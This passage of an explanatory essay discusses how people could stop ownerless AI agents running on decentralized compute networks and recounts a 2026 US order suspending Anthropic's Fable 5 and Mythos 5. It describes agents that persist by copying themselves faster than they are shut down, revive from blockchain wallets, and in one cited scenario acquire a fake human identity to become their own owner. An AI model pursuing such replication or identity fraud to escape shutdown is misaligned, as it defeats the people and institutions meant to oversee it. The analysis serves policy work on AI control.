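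If gateways shared evidence, one could mistake an ordinary customer for the agent, and that customer could lose access everywhere if the others copied its decision. A shared list would need a way to challenge mistakes, and the process would need to be quick for customers whose work depends on the service.

Copies make the problem harder. Qu and colleagues say that a group of copies can persist if the agent creates them faster than people shut them down:

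```
rate of new copies > rate of shutdowns
```

Suppose each copy of the agent makes another every ten days on average. If people find and stop copies after an average of five days, each will have made half a replacement on average, and the group will shrink. If it takes them 20 days, each will have made two, and the group will grow. Freezing the agent's money could also help by leaving it less to spend on new copies.

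Cutting off an agent's inference might also stop it only temporarily. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) says that an agent on a blockchain can't die, only go bankrupt, and that anyone could revive it years later by adding money. This is true of a program stored on the blockchain itself. An agent that uses a language model also needs a server to run its program, and it loses its memory if the server held the only copy. To stop such an agent permanently, people would have to deal with its server and wallet as well as its inference account.

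Hu and Fangting expect control to move to the services around such an agent. Websites could stop listing it, and stablecoin issuers could freeze its funds. They call this "quarantine rather than culling". They also imagine a 2035 technical standard requiring every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and an heir. In their scenario, the rule eventually fails because an agent acquires a fake human identity and becomes its own owner. Such a rule would therefore depend on reliable identity checks.

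Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual automated purchases of computing power and checking for a human in sensitive situations. They would also let authorities seize an agent's funds, while people who materially enabled or benefited from its deployment remained liable. That liability would reduce the accountability gap even if the agent had no owner. But if the agent kept all its earnings, authorities would struggle to prove that a developer was still profiting.

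### How a US order cut off Anthropic's customers

With a closed model, one company can withdraw every copy that customers use. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. The two shared an underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

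Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

| Customers | What they lost | When access returned |
|---|---|---|
| All Fable 5 users worldwide | Fable 5 | July 1, about 19 days later |
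| Some US organizations with Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 | After government approval on June 26, about two weeks later |
| Other Mythos 5 partners | Mythos 5 | Anthropic announced on July 1 that it had restored access |

The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable's users had to wait until the next day for access. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer, since Anthropic promised only to restore those services as quickly as possible.

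The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later found in tests that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The order removed Fable from everyone, but it couldn't have removed K2.7 if Moonshot, Kimi's developer, had published that model's weights, as it usually does.

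Anthropic could have closed one customer's account within minutes, but it couldn't separate foreigners from Americans. The order was therefore fast and easy to enforce, but very imprecise. A single further government decision reversed it.

A similar order would work less well against an open-weight model on decentralized networks. Chutes is an American company and often knows customers only by username, so it might have to drop the model for everyone. Its proposed federation would let companies in other countries continue serving it. Gonka's hosts would have to vote on removing the model. Akash's customers could keep running copies they had already loaded unless their providers closed the leases.

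The difference is much smaller for a single banned account. Anthropic and Chutes can both close an account, and in both cases the customer can look elsewhere. Someone who used an open-weight model might find the same model at another provider, while a Fable customer would have to accept a different one.

### Protection from arbitrary exclusion

The June suspension is good evidence for people who worry about concentrated power. Fable's customers lost access because of a concern about one technique for bypassing its safeguards, though most of them had presumably never used that technique. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Customers looking for a substitute of similar quality would have had fewer options.

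People can object to this kind of exclusion and still think someone should be able to stop a model in some cases. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic supported letting governments block unsafe releases through a clear and fair legal process, but objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

Xu (2026) goes much further in *The Agent Economy*, proposing that AI agents own assets and buy computing power without a human intermediary. Xu argues that banks' identity rules shut agents out and that people could not manually oversee millions of them. Under the proposal, blockchains would let agents pay one another fractions of a cent, and programs would hold the money until a job was done.

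Xu's proposal could make agents easier to refuse, though. Each agent would have a lasting digital identity, and others could attach records of bad behavior to it. A gateway could refuse an agent with a bad record or limit one with no record. This would be more precise than banning all agents, but a falsely accused agent might have no owner to dispute the accusation.

For *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), a Decentralization Research Center report, Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen interviewed 36 people who build or study alternatives to the largest AI companies. They conclude that chip manufacturing and the training of the most advanced models are still concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else. They also argue that these alternatives can be useful without matching the best models.

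This is a reasonable standard for many customers. Someone who loses access to Fable may be able to do most of their work with an open-weight model. But a working alternative can still depend on one gateway, and because chip manufacturing is concentrated, governments can limit how many machines a network can add.

### "Unstoppable" and "decentralized in name only"

Chutes could close an agent's account today, and the agent would have to find another supplier. Even on Akash, the agent would need a provider willing to keep its lease open. People who call these networks unstoppable are mostly describing the model files, since nobody can recall every copy of published weights. Stopping one machine also leaves the others running.

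Critics have a strong case that the decentralization is just for show with Chutes and Bittensor's keyholders. The case is weaker for Gonka and much weaker for Akash, so applying it to every network can go too far.

Someone trying to stop an ownerless agent would therefore have the best chance on Chutes and probably the worst on Akash. Akash would be difficult mostly because they would have to persuade many providers, each of which could stop the agent only on its own machines.

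Hu and Rong would put more of the control into the networks' shared rules, so that control didn't depend on finding and persuading each operator. They want such rules to be legitimate, transparent and open to challenge, and to give no one unchecked power. A rule that made every Akash provider refuse a listed wallet would make it much easier to cut off an ownerless agent, but it would also give whoever kept the list a power over ordinary customers that nobody on Akash has now.
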